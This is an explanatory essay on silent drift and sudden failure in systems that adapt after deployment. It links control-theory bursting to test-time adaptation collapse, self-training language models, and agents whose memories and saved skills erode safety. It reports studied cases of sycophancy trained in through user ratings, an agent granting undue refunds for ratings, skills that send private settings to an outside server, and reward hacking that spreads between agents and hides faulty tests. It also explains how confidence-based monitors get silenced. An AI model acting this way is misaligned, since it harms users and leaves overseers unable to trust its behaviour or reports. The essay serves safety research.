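Bursts don't even require noise. In the slides *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström gives an example in which the model leaves out a constant term *a*:

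$$y(t+1) = \theta_0\,y(t) + a + u(t)$$

The output can settle exactly on the target *y*<sub>0</sub> while the estimate of θ<sub>0</sub> settles at θ<sub>0</sub> + *a*/*y*<sub>0</sub>. With θ<sub>0</sub> = 1.5, *a* = 0.9 and a target of 1, the estimate is 2.4. If the estimate is then held fixed, each disturbance changes sign and shrinks by 10 percent at every step. Halving the target would require an estimate of 3.3, and disturbances would then grow by 80 percent at every step, so the output could not settle. In Åström's simulation of an unstable case, the output repeatedly breaks away from the target and returns.

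Åström also shows that random variation in the parameters, such as the variation caused by adapting to sensor noise, can cause irregular bursts by itself. The size of these bursts has a fat-tailed distribution whose variance can be infinite, so the average error over a quiet period is a poor guide to the risk.

### The Rohrs controversy

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the general form of the system being controlled and that nothing disturbed it, but real systems always have disturbances and fast behaviour that the model omits. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, concluded that these controllers "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

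Their test plant was close to the simple one the controller was designed for, with some additional fast, well-damped dynamics:

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

In one simulation, the target was constant at 2, and a sine wave of size 0.5 disturbed the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but the feedback gain kept drifting until the loop became unstable. In another, with a target of zero and a constant disturbance of 3, the output looked settled for a long time before the system failed.

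The gain drifts because the update rule multiplies the tracking error by the measured output, and the disturbance is present in both. A sine wave multiplied by itself is never negative, so its effect on the gain accumulates instead of cancelling out over a cycle. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. If that disturbance is one tenth as large, the system takes a hundred times as long to become unstable, but it still fails if the disturbance persists.

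A third kind of simulation had no disturbance. The system became unstable when the target contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the real plant's response lags by half a cycle. It settled when the sine wave was at 8 radians per second.

Åström responded to these results in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983) and *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper* (1985), and Anderson's 2005 paper takes up the explanation, accepting the simulations and examining what information the signals carried. A constant target can determine only one combination of the controller's two settings, the gain on the target and the feedback gain. For this plant, the steady output is correct whenever the first exceeds the second by 0.5, so a disturbance can push both upward together without changing the average output. The simplified model is stable at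 any positive feedback gain, but the real plant becomes unstable when that gain, which started at 0.65, reaches about 17.

The sine wave at 16.1 radians per second did supply information, but at a frequency where the simplified model is badly wrong. No controller setting could make the plant match the reference model at that frequency, so the error persisted and the controller kept adapting.

This explanation makes the failures less mysterious and shows that they are not a reason to reject adaptive control in general. Much of the original warning still applies, because an aircraft in cruise or a chemical process at a fixed temperature has a constant target for hours, and its operators can't disturb it just to keep the estimates accurate. Later designs therefore restrict the adaptation with dead zones, leakage (a steady pull toward chosen values) or projection (fixed limits on the estimates).

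### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

Most of these results assume that the prediction is a sum of signals, each multiplied by a parameter. The weights in a neural network's hidden layers instead affect the output nonlinearly. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the usual stability proof combines the tracking error and the parameter error into one quantity, then uses an update rule that keeps it from rising. With nonlinear parameters, generally no update rule cancels the leftover terms. Some guarantees still hold in special cases. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization*, the estimates converge without any excitation, though probably to the wrong value.

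The shortage of information does carry over to large models, because one feedback value on one input constrains, to a first approximation, only one combination of a model's billions of weights. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) shows that learning cannot correct errors at right angles to the current input and may stall at a wrong estimate. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) connects the same problem to online training, where the error can reach zero even if the parameters are wrong or never settle. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that the weights of neural-network flight controllers may drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays bounded, and that persistent excitation is hard to achieve in practice.

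These mathematical arguments are mostly about models that are linear in their learned weights. They also treat distance from the true parameters as what matters, as does *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021), which separates a performance error that engineers can measure from a learning error in the parameters. But a neural network may have no single true setting of its weights. Drift among weights that give identical answers, like those in Bakman and colleagues' rescaled networks, changes nothing a user could notice unless the model is trained further. The drift that should worry an overseer changes the model's answers only on inputs it isn't currently receiving. Counting the weights cannot show how much of the possible drift is of this kind.

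Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, come closest to a direct test. They used theory and simulations to study a small linear network that kept learning from a stream of inputs. The randomness of training moved the weights among settings with equally low error, so the network's internal response to each input kept changing while its performance stayed stable. Responses to more frequent inputs drifted more slowly.

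That supports part of the comparison, since the network drifted internally without the error showing it, and the drift affected rarely seen inputs more. But the network still performed its task. The rare inputs stayed in the training stream, so training kept correcting the network's answers to them. The result therefore does not show that the network would lose a neglected behaviour.

Other evidence is mixed. *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning* (2017) derived conditions under which the weights of a simulated network of spiking neurons should drift. In its simulations, the error kept falling even over unusually long runs, and the researchers saw no need for a remedy. This is mildly reassuring, although the error could also keep falling while the weights drift, until the drift begins to affect performance. Annaswamy and Fradkov judge that a neural network controller would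 be "highly prone" to bursting if the plant changed after training, but they present this as an open problem for analysis and do not report an experiment.

#### Behaviours that deployment seldom exercises

A deployed model's behaviour on rare requests could, in principle, change without affecting the error its overseer monitors. Suppose a linear model gives the answer *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, with both weights equal to 1. Common requests have features (1, 1) and get the answer 2, while rare ones have features (0, 1) and get the answer 1. Both answers are right at first, but then conditions change so that the right answer to common requests becomes 3, while the right answer to rare ones stays at 1. Gradient descent on common requests alone raises both weights to 1.5. The monitored error returns to zero, but the answer to rare requests is now 1.5, which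 is 50% too high.

The damage here comes from the shared weight. If common requests had features (1, 0), training on them wouldn't change *w*<sub>2</sub>, and the rare answer would stay correct. So a lack of data alone doesn't make a behaviour decay. Something has to change the unconstrained weights. This could be overlap with what the model is learning, noise, or weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At 0.1 percent a step, weight decay would halve *w*<sub>2</sub> in about 700 steps if nothing opposed it.

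Drift in a controller is only an analogy for changes in a language model's safety behaviour. A coding assistant that keeps learning from ordinary programming requests might become worse at refusing dangerous ones, and its programming score would not reveal the change. Researchers have measured losses of safety behaviour after further training, but these losses need not follow the controller's pattern of a long silent period and then a burst. None of the experiments described here tests for that pattern in a language model.

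The sudden failure may also look different in a language model. A controller's burst is violent because the plant's response feeds back into the next command. A model that answers separate questions has no such loop, so it would fail by giving a wrong answer when a neglected kind of request returned. An agent that acts repeatedly on the same files or machines does have a feedback loop, and its errors could build on each other. Recovery also depends on an error signal. The controller relearns because the sensor immediately registers the gap between prediction and output, but a language model that wrongly complies with a dangerous request may get approval from the user who made it, and learning from that approval would make the fault worse.

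## Models that adapt to unlabelled data after deployment

Some AI models keep learning without an outside error signal, using only the inputs they receive and their own answers. This is called test-time adaptation, and it is meant to cope with distribution shift, a change in the inputs a model receives or in how inputs relate to correct answers. For example, a model trained to classify clear photographs makes more mistakes on foggy ones, and usually nobody labels the foggy ones.

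### Learning without labels

*Tent* (2020) introduced the best-known method, which runs as a loop. A batch of images arrives, and the model gives each image a probability for every class. The program computes a loss from those probabilities alone, changes some of the weights to reduce it, and uses the changed model on the next batch. Tent's loss is the entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

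Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability the model gives to class *c*. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when the model is evenly split and zero when it is certain, so minimising entropy makes the model more confident. Tent changes only the scale and shift settings of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network.

The other common approach, according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), is to train the model on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions treated as correct answers. In CoTTA, a method from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), the pseudo-labels come from a "teacher", a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly updated average of the model's past weights. CoTTA was an early attempt to adapt to conditions that keep changing. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a model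 in this setting usually has no labels, has little or no access to its original training data, and can make only a few updates per batch.

There are good reasons to expect this to work. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) cites the finding that images with low-entropy predictions are more likely to be classified correctly. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) states that many shifts mainly lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. If fog cuts the confidence in a correct answer from 95 to 70 percent, training the model to be more confident moves that figure back toward 95.

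### Why confidence can rise as accuracy falls

The entropy formula doesn't contain the correct answer, so minimising entropy strengthens wrong answers too. Take a model that chooses between classes A and B. It computes a score *z*, called a logit, and gives A the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The entropy changes with *p* at a rate of ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which equals −*z*, and *p* changes with *z* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two gives:

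$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

Training moves *z* against this gradient, so a positive *z* grows and a negative one becomes more negative. This strengthens whichever answer the model already favours.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 60 percent, but the correct answer is B. Then *z* is 0.405. If training can change *z* directly, with a learning rate of 1, the first step adds 0.097 to it. Confidence in A reaches 90 percent after ten steps and 97 percent after twenty. Training appears to be working, because entropy is the program's only measure of progress and it falls from 0.67 to 0.12. Training on a pseudo-label would also raise confidence in A, and its first step would be four times as large.

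The model's accuracy has not changed yet, because its answer was already wrong. Accuracy falls when several inputs share a weight. Suppose four inputs have logits of 2, 1, 0.4 and −0.5, and training can change only one number, which is added to all four logits. Each step moves that number by the average of *z p*(1 − *p*) over the four inputs.

| Correct class | Answer before | Answer after ten steps |
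|---|---|---|
| A | A, 88% confident | A, 97% confident |
| A | A, 73% confident | A, 92% confident |
| B | A, 60% confident | A, 86% confident |
| B | B, 62% confident | A, 72% confident |

The three positive logits outweigh the negative one and pull it across zero on the fifth step. After ten steps, average confidence has risen from 71 to 87 percent, while accuracy has fallen from 75 to 50 percent. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies the same two effects in real networks. The logits can grow, or they can all shift toward one dominant class, and either change reduces entropy without useful learning.

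Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found the same pattern in images of breast tissue. They trained a model at one hospital and adapted it at others, where about half the images showed tumours. At one hospital the model initially labelled 85 percent of the images normal, and after entropy minimisation it labelled all of them normal. At another, where the initial bias was milder, adaptation reduced the share labelled normal from 62.8 percent to 52.4 percent, close to the true 49.8 percent. Nielen and colleagues conclude that collapse starts when the shift biases the model's predictions, and that adaptation then amplifies this bias.

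An overseer who knew that half the images should show tumours would notice if a model never found any. The same failure would be harder to notice in a screening programme where only one image in a hundred shows a tumour, because the share labelled normal would rise only from about 99 to 100 percent.

### What happens on long streams

Early tests reset the model for each kind of image corruption, so errors had little time to build up. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test called CCC. Each run contains 7.5 million corrupted photographs, ten times as many as the previous standard test. The images change gradually from one kind of corruption to the next, while the difficulty stays constant. The paper defines a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation.

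On the easiest version of CCC, the unadapted model was right 34.1 percent of the time, while Tent averaged 3.9 percent. The older test had been too short to reveal some of the failures. ETA, a method that learns only from confident and varied predictions, raised accuracy from 18.0 to 43.8 percent on the older test but lowered it from 17.3 to 1.1 percent on the medium version of CCC. The best method overall was RDumb, which returns the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps.

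*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods on standard image sequences repeated 20 times and on CCC. The table gives average accuracy with batches of 64 images. CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C are collections of corrupted images with 10 and 1,000 classes respectively.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, 20 times | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
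|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Tent | 20.1% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| CoTTA | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| PeTTA | 83.7% | 36.9% | 13.4% |
| EATA | 61.6% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| RDumb | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% |

EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. A method's good result on one stream is weak evidence of how it will do on another. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) introduced PeTTA and reports stable performance over 40 repetitions of a test sequence, but PeTTA still collapsed on CCC. CoTTA had the best score on the repeated ImageNet-C images, but its accuracy there fell to 3.8 percent with batches of 10.

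High average accuracy can also hide a growing number of errors caused by adaptation. Sójka and colleagues counted the images that the original model classified correctly and the adapted one got wrong. For CoTTA, this number kept rising with each repetition, even where its overall accuracy was far above the original model's. An operator without labels could not count these errors.

CoTTA's teacher is meant to prevent such damage, but it also changes over time, like an updating baseline in a control chart. At each step, its new weights are an average, usually 99.9 percent its old weights and 0.1 percent the adapting model's. The original weights make up half of the teacher after 693 steps and less than 1 percent after about 4,600. The teacher's mistakes become training targets, which leads to more mistakes. Sójka and colleagues found that averaging delays this build-up of errors but doesn't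 stop it.

### Language models that learn from their own votes

Language models can adapt without labels in a similar way. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then rewards responses that match that label.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed how this changes the probability *p* of the majority answer. If each round of training ran to completion, the new probability would be:

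$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β equal to 1, an answer's probability rises from 60 percent to 80, 92 and then 97 percent in three rounds, whether or not the answer is correct. Real training makes only part of this change each round. He and colleagues prove that the probability still converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update strengthens it.

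They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on a large set of mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy on three other sets of problems fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had already reported the same pattern, in which a model improves at first and then optimises for consistency instead of correctness.

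*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, more votes do not help when the majority is wrong. If each response has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, the majority answer from 15 responses is wrong 79 percent of the time, and the majority answer from 65 responses is wrong about 95 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that a decisive wrong majority can look highly reliable, and that in general nobody can identify it without outside information.

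Average scores can also hide the damage from this kind of adaptation. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while three small language models trained on their own most common answers. Overall, the models lost accuracy on 21.6 percent of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on 53.8 percent of the problems, although its score rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. The score rose because the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve.

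The losses depended heavily on how good the model was initially. Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on only 0.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and its average score across four benchmarks rose from 19.3 to 57.6 percent. A more capable model might lose accuracy on equally few of these problems and still lose accuracy on harder ones, where its majority answers are more often wrong.

Lin and colleagues propose tracking the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as an early warning that needs no labels. This share rises early in training and then drops as the votes settle, before the test score visibly falls. Among the problems that Llama eventually failed or got worse at, the correct answer won the vote about 58 percent of the time at first and almost never in the final third of training. An overseer who took stable answers as a sign that the model was working well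 would therefore be most reassured just after wrong answers had become the majority.

### Monitors that read confidence or agreement

An operator without labels often has to judge a model by its confidence, which entropy minimisation changes. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, measured this effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They looked only at images for which CLIP gave the same answer before and after adaptation, so its accuracy on them stayed the same. Across four adaptation methods, average confidence on these images rose by 8.8 to 29.7 percentage points.

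A rise of that size could easily silence an alarm. Suppose an alarm sounds when average confidence drops below 60 percent, and a shift lowers confidence from 75 to 55 percent. Even the smallest rise that Jiang and colleagues measured would bring it back to about 64 percent without correcting any answers.

This can happen even when the inputs do not keep changing. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) used Tent on images with one constant kind of noise. The model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, grew steadily throughout adaptation and tripled.

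Other monitors measure agreement between a model's answers to the same input, rather than its confidence. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) describes one called AETTA, which estimates accuracy by randomly switching off parts of the network and checking how often the answer changes. Agreement alone has the same weakness as confidence, because a model that gives every input the same answer also has high agreement.

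#### A risk bound for adapting models

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed a monitor specifically for models that adapt. It flags a prediction when the model's uncertainty *u*, defined as one minus its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold λ. For ordinary classification errors, the monitor relies on this lower bound:

$$\text{average error} \;\ge\; \text{average } P(u > \lambda) \;-\; P_0(u > \lambda \text{ and correct})$$

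The first term on the right is the share of new predictions that the monitor flags. The second is the share of labelled examples from the original data that the monitor flags even though the model is right. If the monitor flags 40 percent of new predictions, and 8 percent of the original examples were flagged although the model was right, the model must be wrong on at least 32 percent of the new inputs.

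The bound assumes that the share of unnecessary flags on the new data does not exceed the original share plus the share of errors that the monitor fails to flag. Schirmer and colleagues found that this assumption held in nearly all their tests of adapted models, but checking it requires labels for the new data.

Adaptation also changes the scale of the uncertainty. Tent tends to lower it over time, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer predictions. So after each update, the monitor runs the adapted model on the same frozen set of 1,000 labelled examples and sets a new threshold.

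The alarm sounds when the estimated error, after allowing for chance, is more than five percentage points above the original error. If the assumption holds, the monitor has at most a 20 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

The alarm sounded within 25 steps on heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It also detected a real rise in errors on yearbook portraits taken in later years than the training data. It did not sound on normal ImageNet pictures or on satellite images, where errors increased but remained within the limit. When the researchers made Tent collapse in another test by setting its learning rate very high, the alarm sounded soon after the model began giving every image the same label.

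Schirmer and colleagues compared this with a simpler monitor that treats the model's uncertainty as its error rate. As they gradually increased the corruption, the simpler monitor missed the rise in errors in three of four cases. At least one of those cases involved a model that was not adapting, so adaptation is not the only reason uncertainty can be a poor measure of error. The simpler monitor also missed the rise on the yearbook portraits with every adaptation method.

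The better monitor can still miss a confident collapse, because its guarantee covers only false alarms. It does not flag confidently wrong predictions, so they do not raise the bound. If the model in the example were still wrong on 32 percent of inputs but the monitor flagged only 15 percent, the bound would be 7 percent. Schirmer and colleagues found a similar failure with methods that adapt only the network's last layer. Uncertainty varied too little between inputs to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the monitor raised no alarm under a severe shift. A different measure, based on how close an input is to a typical example of its class, gave a tighter bound.

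Like the concept-drift detector, the monitor averages errors over the whole time since deployment, so it is slow to detect a late collapse. Suppose the original error rate is 15 percent and the limit is 20 percent. If the error rate jumps to 60 percent after 1,000 normal steps, the average takes another 125 steps to reach the limit, even if the monitor has every label. After 10,000 normal steps, it takes another 1,250.

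### When a quiet monitor is right

Adaptation often restores accuracy, so a monitor may have no rise in errors to report. On the easiest version of CCC, EATA averaged 48.2 percent accuracy over 7.5 million images, against 34.1 percent for the unadapted model. When Schirmer and colleagues gradually increased the corruption, Tent delayed the point at which errors passed the limit. Until then, the alarm was correctly silent, but as with nightly retraining, the overseer got no sign that conditions had changed.

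Adapting to unlabelled data does not always help. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), 200 steps of training on unlabelled signals made the models' estimation errors 1.2 to 5.4 times as large. Testing each update before accepting it limited the damage, rejecting 91 of 147 proposed updates.

For language models, He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems could avoid collapse. In one experiment, they trained a model separately on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. The model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Adapting to a few questions at a time may therefore be much safer than continuing for thousands of steps.

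## Language models and agents that learn while in use

Language models can also learn from what happens after they answer, such as a user's rating, the outcome of a task or another agent's work. If this learning rewards a bad habit, the habit can become part of the system's baseline for normal behavior. The table shows three ways this can happen.

| Route | What enters | What is updated | Error signal that can disappear |
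|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback as a training signal | Ratings and other reactions | The weights, when the developer retrains the model | Complaints, if users like the bad answers |
| Stored memories and self-written procedures | Records of tasks that seemed to succeed | Notes, instructions and tools, while the weights stay fixed | Refusals and warnings, if the records only describe how to finish a task |
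| Weight updates from deployment data | Logs of the model's own work | The weights, repeatedly | Failures that the reward does not count |

The routes can combine, as when Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions.

### Training on user feedback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

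The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings average 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's combined score is higher by 0.3 − 0.6*w*. Training therefore favours the flattering answer only when the ratings have more than half the weight. When the model switches to flattery, average approval rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so the switch would look like an improvement on a test that measures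 approval.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so they are poor at revealing a flaw in those ratings. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

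OpenAI completed the release by 25 April. It monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trained a new version, tested it and released it, and the fault was there from the first day. This was not continuous online learning, so the case provides no evidence about gradual drift. It does show that user feedback can train a fault into a model and also help the model pass its tests. The fault stayed hidden for about three days, until large numbers of people had used the model.

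Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes cheating easier to notice. A model that games a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas users with work to do are less forgiving. Some of their measurements cover what happens after a user first approves. In a trial of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users really want. This is more plausible for code, which eventually fails if it is wrong, than for personal advice, where a user may never learn that a flattering answer was worse.

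### Memories and procedures that later tasks reuse

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how saved notes affect the safety of agents whose weights stay fixed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B practiced on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from them. With those strategies in its instructions, the agent refused 54.4 percent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 percent, and successfully carried out 20.6 percent, up from 0.6 percent.

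For another experiment, researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback, including ratings, followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent with a history of good ratings for reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Seven leading models gave unsafe responses in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. These figures show that misleading memories can lead to unsafe responses, but they don't measure how often agents form such memories, because the researchers wrote the histories themselves.

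They also ran a simulated customer service job in which the agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then started offering refunds to get high ratings. The customer's rating could not reveal the mistake, because the customer gained from the refund and the company paid for it.

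One misleading success entered the agent's memory, and the agent copied it in later decisions. The agent also had no reason to stop, because its ratings were high. From the outside, the result looks like a burst in an adaptive controller, but nothing had been drifting during the quiet period.

#### Memories of harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's memories can make it less safe even if they come only from harmless tasks. Seven models practised browsing websites or doing simulated household chores, saved what they had learned, and then received harmful requests. To check whether longer instructions alone could explain the change, the researchers also replaced the memories with other text of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that five of the models carried out.

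| Model | No memories | With memories | With other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra text made little difference, so the content of the memories must account for most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the memories describing how to complete a task and almost never when to refuse one. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe. When the researchers added memories of refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless ones.

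Some of the increase occurred because the memories showed the agent how to format its output, rather than because they weakened its caution. The agent then completed harmful tasks that it would otherwise have failed. This explained up to 17 percent of the newly unsafe responses on the web tasks and up to 39 percent on the household tasks, depending on the model. The memories also had a much smaller effect on a second set of web tests, where they raised the share of harmful tasks completed by 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points.

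Biased feedback can add to the damage. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, and stored this feedback in the agent's memory. By the third round, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 83.1 percent of questions, compared with 76.9 percent without the feedback. Both figures are high because the researchers had already filled the memory with misleading entries.

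#### Skills and tools that agents write for themselves

Some agents save whole procedures, called skills, and follow them in later tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends local settings files to an outside server and to save it as the standard setup. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard setup. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the new project's private settings to the same server. Without the skill, the agent handles the second request safely.

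Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method on a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks. They then erased everything except the saved skills and gave each agent three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them for the new tasks, and 15 caused harm. On average, 13.1 percent of the new tasks ended in harm.

When the earlier tasks were all harmless, the average was 1.5 percent, so these agents mostly needed to meet a harmful task before they saved a harmful procedure. In a separate test of two combinations, however, an average of 16 percent of the new tasks ended in harm even though the agents had seen no harmful ones. One block of three harmful tasks raised this to 35.3 percent, and two more blocks raised it only to 41.3 percent.

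Saving skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but in 17 it made the agents carry out more of the harmful tasks. A developer who compared methods only by usefulness would miss this increase. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how such a choice might go wrong. A system that keeps whichever updates score best could keep one that was safe only in the situation where the agent learned it. The survey does not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

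*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each agent that could rewrite its own instructions, memory or tools with an otherwise identical agent that could not. A program then searched for tasks on which only the self-modifying agent behaved unsafely. On the 720 tests the program selected, the self-modifying agents completed 47.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for their partners. The self-modifying agents committed safety failures in 316 of these tests, and their partners committed none.

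The unchanging agent's failure rate was zero because the search targeted cases where that agent stayed safe. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, the self-modifying agents failed 32 percent of the time and the unchanging agents 24 percent. This difference is much smaller, but still too large to attribute to chance. These rates may differ from those in ordinary use, because the search kept revising tasks to provoke failures.

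An update can reduce safety even when it looks harmless. Shao and colleagues let a program redesign the steps that an agent followed to write code. The best design generated three solutions and combined them into one answer, but it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step tended to prefer the most detailed solution, which is usually an advantage but makes the response to a harmful request more dangerous.

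### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also pick up habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

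In teams, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, which automatic tests had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Several other models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one.

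Agents were more likely to copy a cheat because it had been accepted. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw one also cheated. A likely reason is that the cheat showed them how to pass a test that no correct code could pass. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating to 20 percent when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent of agents still cheated when the tests had accepted it.

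Every agent in these experiments had fixed weights, so each one was imitating an example it saw. The adaptation took place in the shared file. As more cheats passed the tests, the file changed, and so did what the next agents saw. A team can therefore adapt even if none of its models learns anything lasting.

The evidence that the habit persists is weaker. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32 percent of the others. But these agents could still see the earlier exchange in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.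 Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would do lasting damage if it entered a long-term memory or a training set.

The cheating also hides the fault in the test. An honest agent fails the test or reports it, and either result gives the overseer a reason to check the test. When agents instead write code that passes, the results look normal.

Agents respond to one another's failures as well as their successes. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had eight agents play a game in which collusion succeeded only if enough of them took part. When two or four were enough, early successes encouraged the others and collusion grew from round to round. Early failures discouraged collusion when it required six or eight agents. Training some of the agents not to collude lowered collusion at first but did not stop it from growing.

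### Safety after harmless further training

Notes and skills can be deleted, but changes to a model's weights are harder to undo. Composer's use of invalid commands is still the clearest example of a lost error signal in deployment. Most measurements of how further training affects safety come from laboratories.

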